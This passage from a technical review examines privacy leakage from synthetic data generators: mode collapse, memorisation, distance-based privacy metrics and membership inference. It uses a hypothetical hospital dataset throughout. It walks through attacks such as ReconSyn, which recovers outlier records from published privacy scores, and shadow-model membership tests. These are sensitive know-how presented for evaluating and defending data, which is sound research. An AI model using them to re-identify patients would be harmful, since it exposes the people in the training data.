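| Batches of 200 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| Batches of 50 | 28.3 | 29.5 |
| Batches of 3,200 with noisy inputs | 34.4 | 32.2 |

With the least randomness, the GAN copied its training images almost exactly and dropped hardly any. As randomness increased, it copied less and dropped more, which suggests that mode collapse is not simply memorisation.

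The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because poor images raise both distances. A blurred output is far from every training image, and it also leaves those images without a close match. The house-number results show selective loss more clearly. With batches of 50, the distance from a training image to the nearest output averaged 9.4 overall, but 26.0 for the 5% of training images with the worst matches. With batches of 3,200, these averages were 1.6 and 2.8. Yazici and colleagues did not examine whether the poorly matched images were outliers.

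Neither experiment measured how well an attacker could identify training records. No published study appears to have varied mode collapse while holding the other factors fixed and then measured leakage, so there is no direct test of whether collapse causes leakage.

### Is collapse a form of memorisation?

Some researchers nevertheless treat collapse as a result of memorisation. In *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) call it a "well-known interpretation" that a collapsed generator or discriminator has memorised some of its training examples. They use this to explain why Bayesian GANs, which draw their parameters from a probability distribution instead of using one best set, collapse less. Earlier work had shown that drawing parameters this way can satisfy differential privacy. They reason that since differential privacy limits memorisation,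 it should also reduce collapse.

Protection against memorisation does not guarantee variety, although it may remove one cause of collapse. A generator that produces the same invented patient regardless of its training data satisfies differential privacy with an epsilon of zero, but it has collapsed completely.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained GANs on 13,233 photographs of faces and on images of breast tissue, with and without limits on how sharply the discriminator's score can change between similar images. The limits narrowed the gap between the discriminator's performance on training data and on new data, and made membership inference less successful. These results support a link between overfitting and membership inference, but do not show whether either causes mode collapse.

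By contrast, Van den Burg and Williams argue that memorisation "differs fundamentally from mode collapse and overfitting". Under their local definition, a model can memorise a record without losing any variety. Their evidence comes from VAEs, and they exclude GANs because a GAN does not provide a density to analyse. They show that memorisation can occur without collapse, but their experiments cannot show that the two are unrelated in GANs.

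The two positions are compatible if one is about causes and the other is about definitions. Dependence on a particular record and failure to cover the data are different properties, as the first and fourth generators show. When a GAN is trained on little data, a discriminator that memorises it may still cause both. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* notes that early research on GANs linked the two, and warns that a loss of variety can hide memorisation of the training data.

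### Repeated faces within a surviving group

Collapse can also occur within a group that is still present in the output. Wu, Wang and colleagues distinguish inter-mode collapse, in which whole categories disappear, from intra-mode collapse, in which every category appears but with little variation. If the hospital's generator produced the right number of children but made them all resemble one child, the collapse would not show up in a count of patients by type.

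One study looked for intra-mode collapse in four leading GANs of the time by searching their output for the face or vehicle with the most close neighbours. It measured similarity with networks trained to recognise individual faces and vehicles. All four GANs had crowded regions. In one StyleGAN trained on celebrity portraits, the 80 nearest neighbours of the most crowded face looked almost identical to it, while those of a randomly chosen face were varied.

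They then tested possible causes one at a time:

- *Imbalanced data.* A training set balanced by race and gender, with no person repeated, gave a highest crowding score of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the celebrity portraits, in which some people appear up to 28 times.
- *Chance.* Ten training runs with different random starts gave nearly the same average crowding.
- *Length of training.* Average crowding fell from 0.51 to 0.43 as training continued, but it did not disappear.
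- *Architecture.* Crowding persisted in two types of GAN at four image resolutions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that none of these factors causes the collapse and that there must be a more basic cause. The results rule out each factor as the only cause, but some of the factors affected how severe the collapse was. Longer training reduced crowding, and one type of GAN had an average score about 0.1 higher than the other at every resolution except one, where the difference was slightly smaller.

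In another experiment, they deliberately produced crowding. They trained one StyleGAN on 18,000 portraits of different people, 6,000 from each of three racial groups, and a second model on the same portraits plus 1,000 copies of one face from each group. The highest crowding score rose from 0.59 to 0.81. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones overall, barely changed, from 15.4 to 15.9.

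Duplicates can therefore cause intra-mode collapse, and diffusion models also copy them most readily. Duplication is another shared cause of collapse and copying, but it cannot be the only one, because the crowding also occurred when no person was repeated in the training data. Diffusion models have no discriminator, but those that overproduce common features before they begin to copy may show a related loss of variety.

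The privacy risk depends on whether the repeated face belongs to someone in the training data. If it does, the model resembles the third generator in the example, which exposes one person many times. If the model invented the face, it is closer to the fourth. Wu, Wang and colleagues warn that a repeated identity could come from the training data, but they do not investigate this. Comparing the faces the model repeats most with the training photographs would test it directly.

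### Attacks that use over-represented regions

If collapse concentrates exposure, the training records in overproduced regions should be easier to identify. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks against GANs by Leveraging Over-representation Regions*, appear to test this. Their attacker has both the generator and the discriminator but no training data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Generate images from the target GAN and use them to train a second GAN. The attacker knows exactly which images the second GAN trained on.
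2. Run those images, and others that the second GAN did not train on, through its discriminator.
3. Divide the range of discriminator scores into 100 bands. For each band, find the share *r*<sub>in</sub> of all the training images that fall in it and the corresponding share *r*<sub>out</sub> of the other images, and calculate

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{r_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{in}}+r_{\text{out}}}$$

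4. Run a real photograph through the target GAN's discriminator, find its band and use that band's confidence as evidence that the photograph was in the training data.

If a band contains 3% of the training images and 1% of the others, its confidence is 0.75.

Hu and Pang attacked two GANs, each of which they had trained on 60,000 portraits. They tested the attack on 10,000 of these portraits and 10,000 that the GANs had not trained on. The attack flagged a portrait as training data only at the very highest confidence. Against StyleGAN, 96% of the flagged portraits were training data on average, but the attack found only about three of the 10,000 training portraits in the test set. Against PGGAN, an older model, 59% of the flagged portraits were training data, and the attack found about 39. Overall accuracy was about 50% against both GANs, the same as guessing.

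The StyleGAN result shows that an attack that is useless on average can still identify a few people with high confidence. It is less informative about collapse because the over-represented regions in this attack are bands of the discriminator's score, and two very different faces can have the same score. Hu and Pang do not show that the people they identified resembled the faces the GAN produced most often.

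The reverse claim, that records the generator drops are harder to attack, also seems to lack a direct test. It is plausible when the attacker sees only synthetic data and looks for the output nearest to the target, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues. In the example, the second generator produces nothing near an outlier whether or not it was in the training data, so the attacker learns little from the distance to the nearest output.

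Mode collapse is less likely to protect records from an attacker who has the discriminator, because the discriminator trains on every real record, including those the generator never produces. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2019) introduced membership inference attacks that use a discriminator's ability to recognise its training data. When Hu and Pang ran one of these attacks on their StyleGAN, it was right about 56% of the time, which is slightly better than guessing, and it applied to many more people than the attack Hu and Pang designed.

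Dropping a record could even make this kind of attack easier. By the formula for the best discriminator, a record scores about 0.5 in a well-covered region, where real and synthetic records are equally common, and a real record with no synthetic ones nearby scores 1. If the discriminator has learned that high score from the woman's record alone, the score may reveal that she was in the training data. Real discriminators may not follow this prediction for isolated records. The risk would disappear if the hospital discarded the discriminator, as developers normally do.

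### Repeated training on synthetic data

So far, each generator has trained on real records. When generators train on the output of earlier ones, copying and loss of variety can reinforce each other, even without a discriminator. Suppose the first generator in the example supplies the training data for a second copier, which supplies a third, and so on, with 1,000 records each time. Every round loses some records by chance:

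| Rounds of copying | Original people still present | Copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 632 | 1.6 |
| 2 | about 469 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 268 | 3.7 |
| 10 | about 158 | 6.3 |

An outlier's record is no more likely to disappear than any other, but it is the only one of its kind, so the kind disappears with it. Each common group begins with 99 records and still has about 16 of them after ten rounds. On average, only one or two of the ten outliers remain, and their records now appear several times each. Copying alone has reduced the variety of the data, and every remaining record still belongs to a real person.

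Real generators usually produce new records at first. Shi, Wu and colleagues studied such chains of diffusion models in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025). In their main experiments, the first model trained on up to 32,768 real CIFAR-10 images, and each later model trained from scratch on only images generated by the previous model. They measured novelty as the average distance from a generated image to the nearest image in the training set of the model that generated it.

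Novelty fell almost exponentially from one model to the next. With a dataset of 32,768 images, the early models produced new pictures, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training data. The change came sooner with smaller datasets, and with 1,024 images even the first model copied.

The number of training images stayed the same in every round, so a shrinking dataset cannot explain the change. Shi and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They estimated it from the distance ε(*x*) between each image and its nearest neighbour in the same training set:

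$$\hat H=\text{constant}+\frac{d}{n}\sum_{x}\log\varepsilon(x)$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of images. The constant depends only on *d* and *n*, so in a dataset of fixed size the estimate falls only when images move closer to their neighbours. The images gathered into many small clusters, although the dataset as a whole covered almost as wide an area as before. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of novelty, while the overall variance of the images was a much weaker guide.

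Part of this correlation probably arises because both measures use distances to the nearest neighbour. In a tightly clustered dataset, even a new image from the same distribution would lie close to a training image and so score low on novelty. The side-by-side pictures of outputs and their nearest training images are therefore important evidence that the later models copied training images. Shi and colleagues do not rigorously explain why entropy falls, but suggest that limited data, training and sampling errors, and model biases may all contribute.

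The tenth model in such a chain reproduces images made by the ninth, and these do not necessarily show real people. The chain exposes a real person only if an early model copied that person's record and later models reproduced the copy. This is most likely when the first dataset is small, as with the 1,024 images. A high rate of copying in a late generation is therefore weak evidence of exposure unless someone also compares the output with the original records.

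The risk is different when developers keep the real data. In a second setting, Shi and colleagues pooled the real images with all earlier synthetic images and chose a fixed-size training set from the pool for each new model. Random selection gradually replaces real images with synthetic ones. To preserve variety, they proposed repeatedly adding the image furthest from those already chosen. This slowed the decline in novelty and improved image quality.

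The method favours isolated images, many of which are real because synthetic images cluster together. In an experiment with 8,192 portraits, about 5,300 (65%) of the images in the eighth model's training set were real, compared with about 1,000 (12.5%) under random selection. A hospital that used this method would keep returning its most unusual patients' records to the training data, and the 31-year-old woman's would be among the first chosen. Shi and colleagues measured copying relative to each model's whole training set, so their results do not show how much the method changes the exposure of real outliers.

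## Privacy measures based on uniqueness and distance

The four generators in the last example copy different numbers of people, but a hospital cannot tell which of them its generator resembles just by reading the synthetic rows. The easiest way to find out is to compare those rows with the real records, which requires neither retraining nor access to the model's parameters. Companies that sell synthetic data rely heavily on such comparisons. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve such companies and found that all of them used at least one measure or filter of this kind, and that six did not offer differential privacy.

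### Identical matches and closest records

The simplest measure is the identical match share, the fraction of synthetic rows that equal a training record in every column. It misses a row that differs from a patient's record only by one day in the admission date, and it counts rows that match a heart patient's record by chance because the values in it are common.

Finding near copies requires a distance. A typical choice adds up the differences in the numeric columns and the number of categorical columns that disagree. The distance from a synthetic row *s* to its closest record in the training data *T* is

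$$d(s)=\min_{x\in T}\operatorname{dist}(s,x)$$

A small distance between a generated record and a training record does not prove copying, because the records of two ordinary heart patients may be just as close. The comparison therefore needs a holdout set of real records from the same source that the hospital keeps out of training. Their distances to the training data show how close new records come without copying.

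The usual pass/fail test, as Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The DCR Delusion*, finds the distance from the training data within which the closest 5% of synthetic rows lie. The synthetic data pass if this distance is at least as large as the same measure for the holdout records. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes counting the synthetic rows that lie closer to a training record than to any holdout record. If the training and holdout sets are the same size and nothing has leaked, this should be about half of the rows.

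Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, use a continuous scale. They find the distance within which the closest 2% of holdout records lie, and count the share *q* of synthetic rows that fall below it. For datasets of equal size, their rescaled measure is

$$\text{closest-record risk}=\frac{q-0.02}{0.98}$$

The measure is 0 if the synthetic rows are as close to the training data as new real records would be, 1 if every row falls below the threshold, and −0.0204 if none does.

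### Singling-out attacks

These distances combine all the columns, but a person can stand out through only two or three of them. Giomi and colleagues included an attack for this case in Anonymeter, their open-source software for measuring privacy risk:

1. Search the synthetic data for a value or combination of values that occurs in only one row, such as "female, 31, this postcode".
2. Guess that exactly one real record has that combination.
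3. Repeat this for many combinations, and check the guesses against the training data and against control records that the generator did not train on.
4. Compare the two success rates:

$$\text{singling-out risk}=\frac{\text{success on training data}-\text{success on control data}}{1-\text{success on control data}}$$

If 30% of the guesses are right for the training data and 10% for the control data, the risk is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

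A correct guess identifies someone more reliably when the data cover a whole population. In a sample, a second person with the same combination of attributes may be missing from the data. Snoke (2026) warns in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that a full census removes this protection. A census also leaves no control group, since nobody is outside the data.

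### The four generators compared

Suppose that all 1,000 training records in the example differ and that newly invented rows lie about as close to the training data as holdout records do. Suppose also that the singling-out attack guesses complete rows and discards repeated rows first. The measures then give these results:

| Generator | Identical matches | Closest-record risk | Singling-out risk | Share of people copied |
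|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everyone at random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| Copies two groups only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.197 |
| Mostly new records | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| New records from two groups | 0 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two copying generators get the same result on all three measures, although one exposes more than three times as many people as the other. The measures are shares of the output, which consists entirely of copies in both cases, so they cannot show how those copies are distributed among people.

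The generator that repeats one outlier 100 times scores 0.1 on identical matches, the same as a generator that copies 100 different people once each. The first generator's singling-out risk is almost zero because only one of its 901 different rows belongs to a real person. If the attack keeps repeated rows, the risk falls to exactly zero because the outlier's record no longer looks unique and the attack never guesses it.

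A single copy is even easier to miss. If the generator outputs the outlier's record once, the share of identical matches is 0.001 and the average distance falls by about a tenth of a per cent. In the pass/fail test, about 50 of the 1,000 synthetic rows should lie within the holdout records' 5% distance, but chance typically moves this number by about ten, so one more row makes no visible difference, even if it contains the 31-year-old woman's complete record.

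The measures can also give false positives. The last generator scores about 0 only if its two surviving groups are no denser than the others. If it collapses onto unusually dense groups, its rows lie closer to real records and the closest-record risk rises, even though it copies no one. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) makes the same criticism of closest-record measures in general: the measured risk is high in a tight cluster, although no single record there has much influence on the output.

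### Distances in both directions

The last column of the table reverses the comparison. It starts from each training record and looks for the closest synthetic row, as *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) does with one distance per patient:

$$d(x)=\min_{s\in S}\operatorname{dist}(x,s)$$

where *S* is the synthetic data. Distances from the output to the patients show how much of the output is too close to real records, while distances from the patients to the output show how many patients have a close match. Only the second direction separates the two copying generators.

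Averages can also make privacy look better than it is when distance is measured from each person to the output. The generator that copies two groups outputs 197 people's records word for word, but the average distance is large because the 802 people outside those groups have no close match. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) corrects for this by dividing a low percentile of the training records' distances by the same percentile for holdout records. Holdout records from the missing groups are also far from the output, so losing those groups affects both distances. At the fifth percentile, the ratio is zero for both copying generators, which reveals the copying. It stays near 1 for the generator that repeats one outlier, because one person in 1,000 does not affect a fifth percentile. To find that person, the hospital has to look at the individual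 distances, starting with the smallest.

Distances between synthetic records help detect mode collapse. The generator that invents records from two groups puts about 500 in each, compared with 99 in the real data, so its records are more crowded than the real ones. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) treats such crowding as a possible sign of collapse.

### Ranking records by isolation

A hospital can also look for vulnerable patients before it trains a generator. Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, rank records by their average distance to their *k* nearest neighbours in the real data:

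$$V_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(x,x_j)$$

They use five neighbours, and the distance between two records is

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{F_{\text{cat}}}{F}\,a(x,y)-\frac{F_{\text{num}}}{F}\cos(x_{\text{num}},y_{\text{num}})$$

Here *F* is the number of columns, of which *F*<sub>cat</sub> are categorical and *F*<sub>num</sub> numeric, and *a* is the share of categorical columns in which the records match. The last term compares the numeric values after rescaling each column from 0 to 1. In a table with ten categorical columns, a heart patient whose five nearest neighbours each match him on nine columns scores 0.1. If the woman's nearest neighbours match her on only five columns, she scores 0.5.

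The cosine depends on the proportions between numeric values and ignores their overall size. If age were the only numeric column, it would not affect the ranking, so the ranking would not reflect that the woman is unusually young for her disease. Ordinary distances avoid this problem, and Meeus and colleagues obtained similar results with them on Adult, a 15-column extract from the 1994 United States census.

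The ranking saves a great deal of computation. A strong membership inference attack on one person requires training thousands of comparison generators, which took between 1.5 and 6 hours per record in these experiments. Testing everyone in a dataset of 1,000 people would have taken up to 250 days. Earlier studies therefore attacked only a few people, chosen because they had one rare value or because their combination of values would be improbable if the columns were independent. Meeus and colleagues chose ten records by each method and attacked them through the synthetic data. The average scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were:

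| How the ten records were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
| One rare value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Improbable if columns were independent | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

Synthpop generates one column at a time with decision trees, and BayNet uses a network of dependencies between columns. Isolation was the best predictor of a record's vulnerability in all four cases, probably because it takes combinations of values into account. It also identified more vulnerable records than the other methods when the generator was differentially private with a large epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the attacks failed whichever records they targeted.

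The table also shows that people chosen at random were not always safe, and a later test confirmed this. Yao and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 people from Adult using BayNet's output. The attack scored at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. The 100 most isolated records included more vulnerable people than a random 100 would have, but many vulnerable people were not among them. The ranking is a good way to choose whom to test first, but a low rank does not show that someone is safe. The ranking is also the same for every generator, because it uses only the real data.

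### Measuring a known amount of risk

A measure of privacy risk should rise when privacy gets worse. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested whether common measures do this by adding risk in three ways. They used the Adult dataset, Texas hospital discharge records with 28 columns, and 1940 United States census records with 37 columns. They published the study in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026.

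One experiment simulated direct leaks by treating real records from outside the training set as synthetic data and adding 0% to 100% of the training records to them, in steps of 20%. Most measures rose in proportion to the leak. The share of identical matches, the closest-record risk and the singling-out risk all started near 0 and ended at or near 1.

The second test was closer to practice. The researchers first trained generators until the error on validation records, which are outside the training data, was at its lowest. They then produced overfitted versions in which this error was up to twice as high. For RealTabFormer, a transformer that generates a table one value at a time, the measures changed as follows between the normal and the most overfitted version:

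| Measure | Adult | Texas | 1940 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical matches | 0 to 0.868 | 0 to 0.016 | 0.001 to 0.943 |
| Closest-record risk | 0.001 to 0.533 | −0.001 to 0.478 | 0.005 to 0.570 |
| Singling-out risk | 0.028 to 0.762 | 0.031 to 0.674 | 0.027 to 0.790 |

On Adult, a closest-record risk of 0.533 means that about 54% of the synthetic rows were below the threshold, compared with 2% for the normal version. On Texas, fewer than 2% of the rows were identical to a training record, but the other two measures rose almost as much as on Adult. This suggests that the generator was producing near copies, which exact matching does not detect.

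The exact values are harder to interpret. An identical row is at distance zero, so it should also count towards the closest-record risk. By the definitions, that risk should have been at least 0.866 on Adult, but it was 0.533. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues advise readers to compare how the measures respond to added risk rather than their exact values, and this discrepancy supports that advice.

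Overfitting did not always lead to copying. With Synthpop, the singling-out risk rose from 0.015 to 0.484 on the Adult dataset but only from 0.015 to 0.026 on the Texas dataset, where the closest-record risk stayed at its minimum. A hospital therefore cannot infer its own risk from the same software's results on another dataset.

The third test, with differentially private generators, was uninformative. The researchers raised epsilon from 1 to 100 in PATE-GAN and AIM, a method that adds noise to selected summary tables, but most measures barely changed. The clearest exception was the singling-out risk for AIM on the Texas dataset, which rose from 0.007 to 0.128. Both generators produced such poor data that a classifier could easily tell their rows from real ones. PATE-GAN's closest-record risk was −0.0204 on all three datasets, so almost none of its rows came as close to a real record as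 the closest 2% of holdout records did. Unrealistic data can score well on these measures even without privacy protection.

### Removing the outliers

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also removed the most isolated 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the real records before training, and repeated the measurements with normal and overfitted generators. On Texas, most attacks became much weaker, especially against overfitted generators. On Adult and the 1940 census, the only attack that clearly weakened was the one that compares the density of the synthetic data at a person's record with the density of other real data there.

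They suggest that the difference comes from the types of columns and their ranges of values. In the Texas data, 21 of the 28 columns are categorical, many with few possible values, so outliers may be obvious targets for many kinds of attack. The other datasets have a smaller proportion of categorical columns and wider ranges of values. Another possible reason is that an overfitted generator also copies ordinary people's records. If most of the output is such copies, removing a tenth of the training records barely changes an average. This explanation fits the closest-record measure, which was higher for the overfitted generators however many outliers the researchers removed.

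### Data that pass the tests and still leak

From these experiments, Plasencia Palacios and colleagues conclude that distance measures and simple attacks largely agree, and that the choice between them might depend on reliability and speed, which favours distances. Ganev and De Cristofaro had argued that distance measures cannot establish privacy, giving examples of data that pass every test but obviously leak. For instance, publishing an exact copy of the holdout set would expose real patients, but the copy passes because it is exactly as far from the training data as the holdout set is.

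Another of their examples resembles mode collapse. The synthetic data contain an almost exact copy of every outlier, plus one harmless record repeated five times for every training record. With 1,000 training records, ten of them outliers, the copies would make up about 0.2% of the output. The test is based on the closest 5%, so the repeated record determines the result and the data pass. Copies can go undetected in the same way when a generator has collapsed onto an invented record.

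Yao and colleagues looked for such failures in real generators. On each of three datasets, they trained BayNet, CTGAN and a simpler method that samples each column independently, then attacked 100 isolated people in each of the nine combinations. In seven of these, every synthetic dataset passed a strict version of the test that also checked identical matches. In most of the nine, the attack still scored at least 0.6 for many people and above 0.8 for some. With BayNet on the UK census, 12% of the synthetic datasets failed the test, but including them did not improve the attack.

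They also trained ten models each of two kinds of diffusion model for tables, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test. For most of these datasets, an attacker with only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the training records tested with no false alarms. The average distance to the training data did not predict the attack's success. The highest correlation was 0.47, and it linked larger distances to more successful attacks, the opposite of what would be expected. With only ten models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

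Distance measures fail for one person in the Adult dataset, whose record is the only one with "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. CTGAN produced that value in 92% of its synthetic datasets when trained with the record and in none when trained without it. An attacker who only looked for the value would have an advantage of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. But the synthetic rows with this value differed from the person's record in other columns, and other synthetic rows were closer to it. The measure gives every column equal weight, so one revealing value hardly changes the distance. In the hospital's data, a rare diagnosis code could expose the woman in the same way.

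A singling-out attack could detect this leak if the value occurred in exactly one synthetic row. But this would be one correct guess among up to 2,000, so the reported risk would barely change, and the hospital could miss the leak unless it examined the individual guesses.

### How published scores can expose outliers

Ganev and De Cristofaro's second objection is that the scores themselves reveal information about the real data. Some companies let customers generate as much data as they like, add rows of their own and see the privacy scores for the result. To test whether someone was in the training data, a customer can submit a synthetic dataset once without that person's record and once with it. If the number of identical matches rises, the record was in the training data.

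The two researchers extended this into an attack called ReconSyn, which recovers complete records without knowing anything about the people in the data:

1. Generate a large synthetic dataset and find its small, isolated clusters, where outliers are likely to be.
2. Submit a row from such a cluster together with about 100 copies of a common row whose distance is already known. The score then reveals the isolated row's own distance to the training data.
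3. Keep every row at distance zero, since it is a real record.
4. For rows that are close but not identical, change one column at a time and watch the distance until it reaches zero.

ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the targeted outliers from five generators trained on tables and simple images. On a small version of Adult, it recovered more than 95% of the outliers even under differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1, because the scores come from the real data and bypass the generator's protection. It also recovered all 192 outliers when the "generator" picked the values in each column at random.

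That last result also limits the objection. A generator that picks values at random has memorised no one, so the leak came entirely from the scores, and a hospital that keeps its scores private is not exposed to this attack. With one synthetic dataset and its scores, the attack recovered only 8% to 17% of the outliers in the small version of Adult, where most of its guesses were wrong, and none in the other datasets. Published scores are therefore most dangerous when customers can request them repeatedly.

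Filters that delete synthetic rows too close to a real record can also leak information about that record. In a large enough sample, the deletions leave a hole around each outlier, and the position of the hole reveals the record. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this attack on two-dimensional data, but found that it does not work on data with many columns unless the attacker targets particular records.

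### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree about distance measures partly because they varied different things. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues compared generators that copied almost nothing with generators that copied a large part of their training data. Any reasonable measure should rise with that much copying, so a strong correlation between measures is unsurprising. Yao and colleagues mostly studied generators that produced few close copies and asked whether an attacker could still detect individual people. Distances detect widespread copying but are a poor guide to whether someone can find out that a particular person was a patient.

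The studies also used different attacks. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested only attacks that use the synthetic data without training comparison generators. Many of these look for rows similar to a real record, so they tend to agree with distance measures. They argue that stronger attacks need unrealistic resources, and that European data protection law considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use. That argument is fair for an attack that trains 1,000 generators for each target, but it does not apply to the Dutch-born person. Anyone who knew that nobody else in the data came from the Netherlands could have found that person by searching for one word.

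Researchers on both sides have commercial ties. Five of the nine researchers on the Plasencia Palacios study work at Aindo, a synthetic data company that, according to Ganev and De Cristofaro, uses a distance measure and does not offer differential privacy. Ganev, one of Yao's co-authors, worked for Hazy, a competitor that did offer it. The evidence that distance tests miss individual leaks is nevertheless stronger, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that passing a test does not establish privacy. A hospital can still use a distance test to detect widespread copying within minutes.

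### Extreme-value tests

Some of these failures come from averaging, and a test that concentrates on the closest rows can avoid them. Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the smallest and largest values in a sample. They measure the distance from each training record to its nearest neighbour in the training data and fit a curve to the smallest distances. In one of the two forms they use, the probability that a real record's nearest neighbour is closer than *u* is

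$$p(u)=1-e^{-Au^{\alpha}}$$

where the data determine *A* and α. If the generator has leaked nothing, the probability that at least *r* of its *M* rows lie within *u* of a training record is

$$P(u,r)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{M}{k}\,p(u)^k\,(1-p(u))^{M-k}$$

Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 rows and *p*(*u*) is 1 in 10,000. One row within that distance is unremarkable, because it would occur by chance in about 10% of releases. Three such rows would occur by chance in only about one release in 6,500. Unlike a fixed distance limit, this calculation accounts for the size of the release.

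PRIVET then calculates the same probability for distances to real test records that the generator did not train on. Each synthetic row's leak score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A score of −3 means the closeness to the training data is 1,000 times less probable than the closeness to the test data. PRIVET can also estimate the total number of leaked rows.

Szatkownik and colleagues tested PRIVET on real genetic sequences. They treated a third of them as synthetic and, in a tenth of these, replaced part of the sequence with data from a similar training record. When they replaced at least 20% of a sequence, PRIVET found about as many leaks as an earlier method that labels each row, and raised fewer false alarms.

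The method can also find copies in output that is poor overall. A diffusion model trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produced mostly blurred pictures, which were further from the training images than those images were from one another. But the smallest distances to the training images were much shorter than those to the test images, and the generated pictures in the closest pairs were memorised. An average distance would have suggested that the model had learned its data too poorly to copy it.

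Szatkownik and colleagues caution that a good score does not guarantee privacy, because the method can detect only leaks that make a row unusually close by the chosen distance. It would probably miss the value "Holland-Netherlands", for example. It can also miss leaks of outliers, because dense regions contain most of the very small distances and so largely determine the fitted curve. Suppose typical heart patients lie about 1 unit from their nearest neighbour and the woman lies 50 units from hers. A synthetic row 2 units from her record almost certainly derives from it, but 2 units is not an unusually small distance for the dataset as a whole.

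Dividing the distance to the nearest real record by the distance to the second nearest corrects for this. The one-third rule in the diffusion experiments uses this ratio, as do several companies. The ratio would be about 0.04 for the row near the woman's record and close to 1 for a typical heart patient. But the companies' tests, like the other pass/fail tests, usually compare only the fifth percentile of these ratios, so a single row near her record would still not affect the result.

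## Privacy measures based on a record's influence

A distance measures how close the synthetic rows are to the 31-year-old woman's record, but not whether her record affected them. Measuring that effect requires training generators with and without her record and comparing their output.

### Testing one record with shadow models

A shadow model is a generator trained to imitate the one under attack. Stadler and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target's record, the training algorithm and the sizes of the real and synthetic datasets, and who has a reference set of records from the same population. The test has six steps:

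1. Draw several training sets at random from the reference data.
2. Train a generator on each, produce several synthetic datasets from it and label them "out".
3. Add the target's record to the same training sets, train again and label the new synthetic datasets "in".
4. Reduce every synthetic dataset to a short list of numbers.
5. Train a classifier to tell the two labels apart from these numbers.
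6. Apply the classifier to the published data.

The fourth step is needed because a whole table has too many values for a classifier to learn from a few examples. Stadler and colleagues tried simple column statistics, counts of each value, and correlations between columns. Yao and colleagues counted how many synthetic rows match the target on randomly chosen sets of columns. They trained 1,000 shadow models for each target, half of them on data that included the target's record.

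The highest advantage any attacker could reach equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the record. This distance is the largest change the record makes to the probability of any event, so it measures the record's influence on the output. A real classifier achieves only part of this maximum advantage. An attack that reliably succeeds therefore proves that the record influences the output, but a failed attack doesn't rule out influence, because the classifier may have used the wrong features.

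The test needs a lot of data as well as computing time. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, cite a study that needed 75,000 records to evaluate attacks on datasets of 1,000. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, object that few attackers would have so much reference data or know the generator's exact settings. A hospital testing its own generator knows the settings but may not have the extra records.

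Scassola and colleagues at the synthetic data company Aindo propose a test that takes less computation because it trains the generator only twice. The two training sets share some records, and each also has its own group of target records. A classifier learns to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, and the privacy score measures how well it assigns the real target records to the right training set. The test needs at most twice as many records as one training set contains. However, it gives one score for all the targets together, so it cannot show whether the generator exposes the woman in particular.

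### Outliers compared with typical records

Stadler and colleagues used shadow models to compare five outliers with five randomly chosen people in each of two datasets, Adult and the Texas hospital records. They picked the outliers by hand for rare categories or extreme numbers, such as very high hospital charges. The generators were BayNet, CTGAN and IndHist, which draws each column independently. The real and synthetic datasets had 1,000 records each, and the attacker had 10,000 reference records and ten shadow models.

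The attacker had almost no advantage against the people chosen at random. When the attacker used simple column statistics, the average advantage was above 0.2 for four of the five Texas outliers, whichever generator produced the data. Against CTGAN, it was above 0.7 for three of them. For one outlier it was above 0.995, so publishing the synthetic data revealed that this person was in the real data almost as surely as publishing the real records would have.

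Which people were most exposed depended on the generator and on the statistics the attacker used. For the three outliers most exposed by CTGAN, the attacker's advantage fell as low as 0.23 with IndHist. On Adult, the highest advantage against IndHist was 0.36 when the attacker used column statistics. It rose above 0.68 with correlations, and a different person became the most exposed. IndHist does not model correlations, so its design gave no reason to expect this leak.

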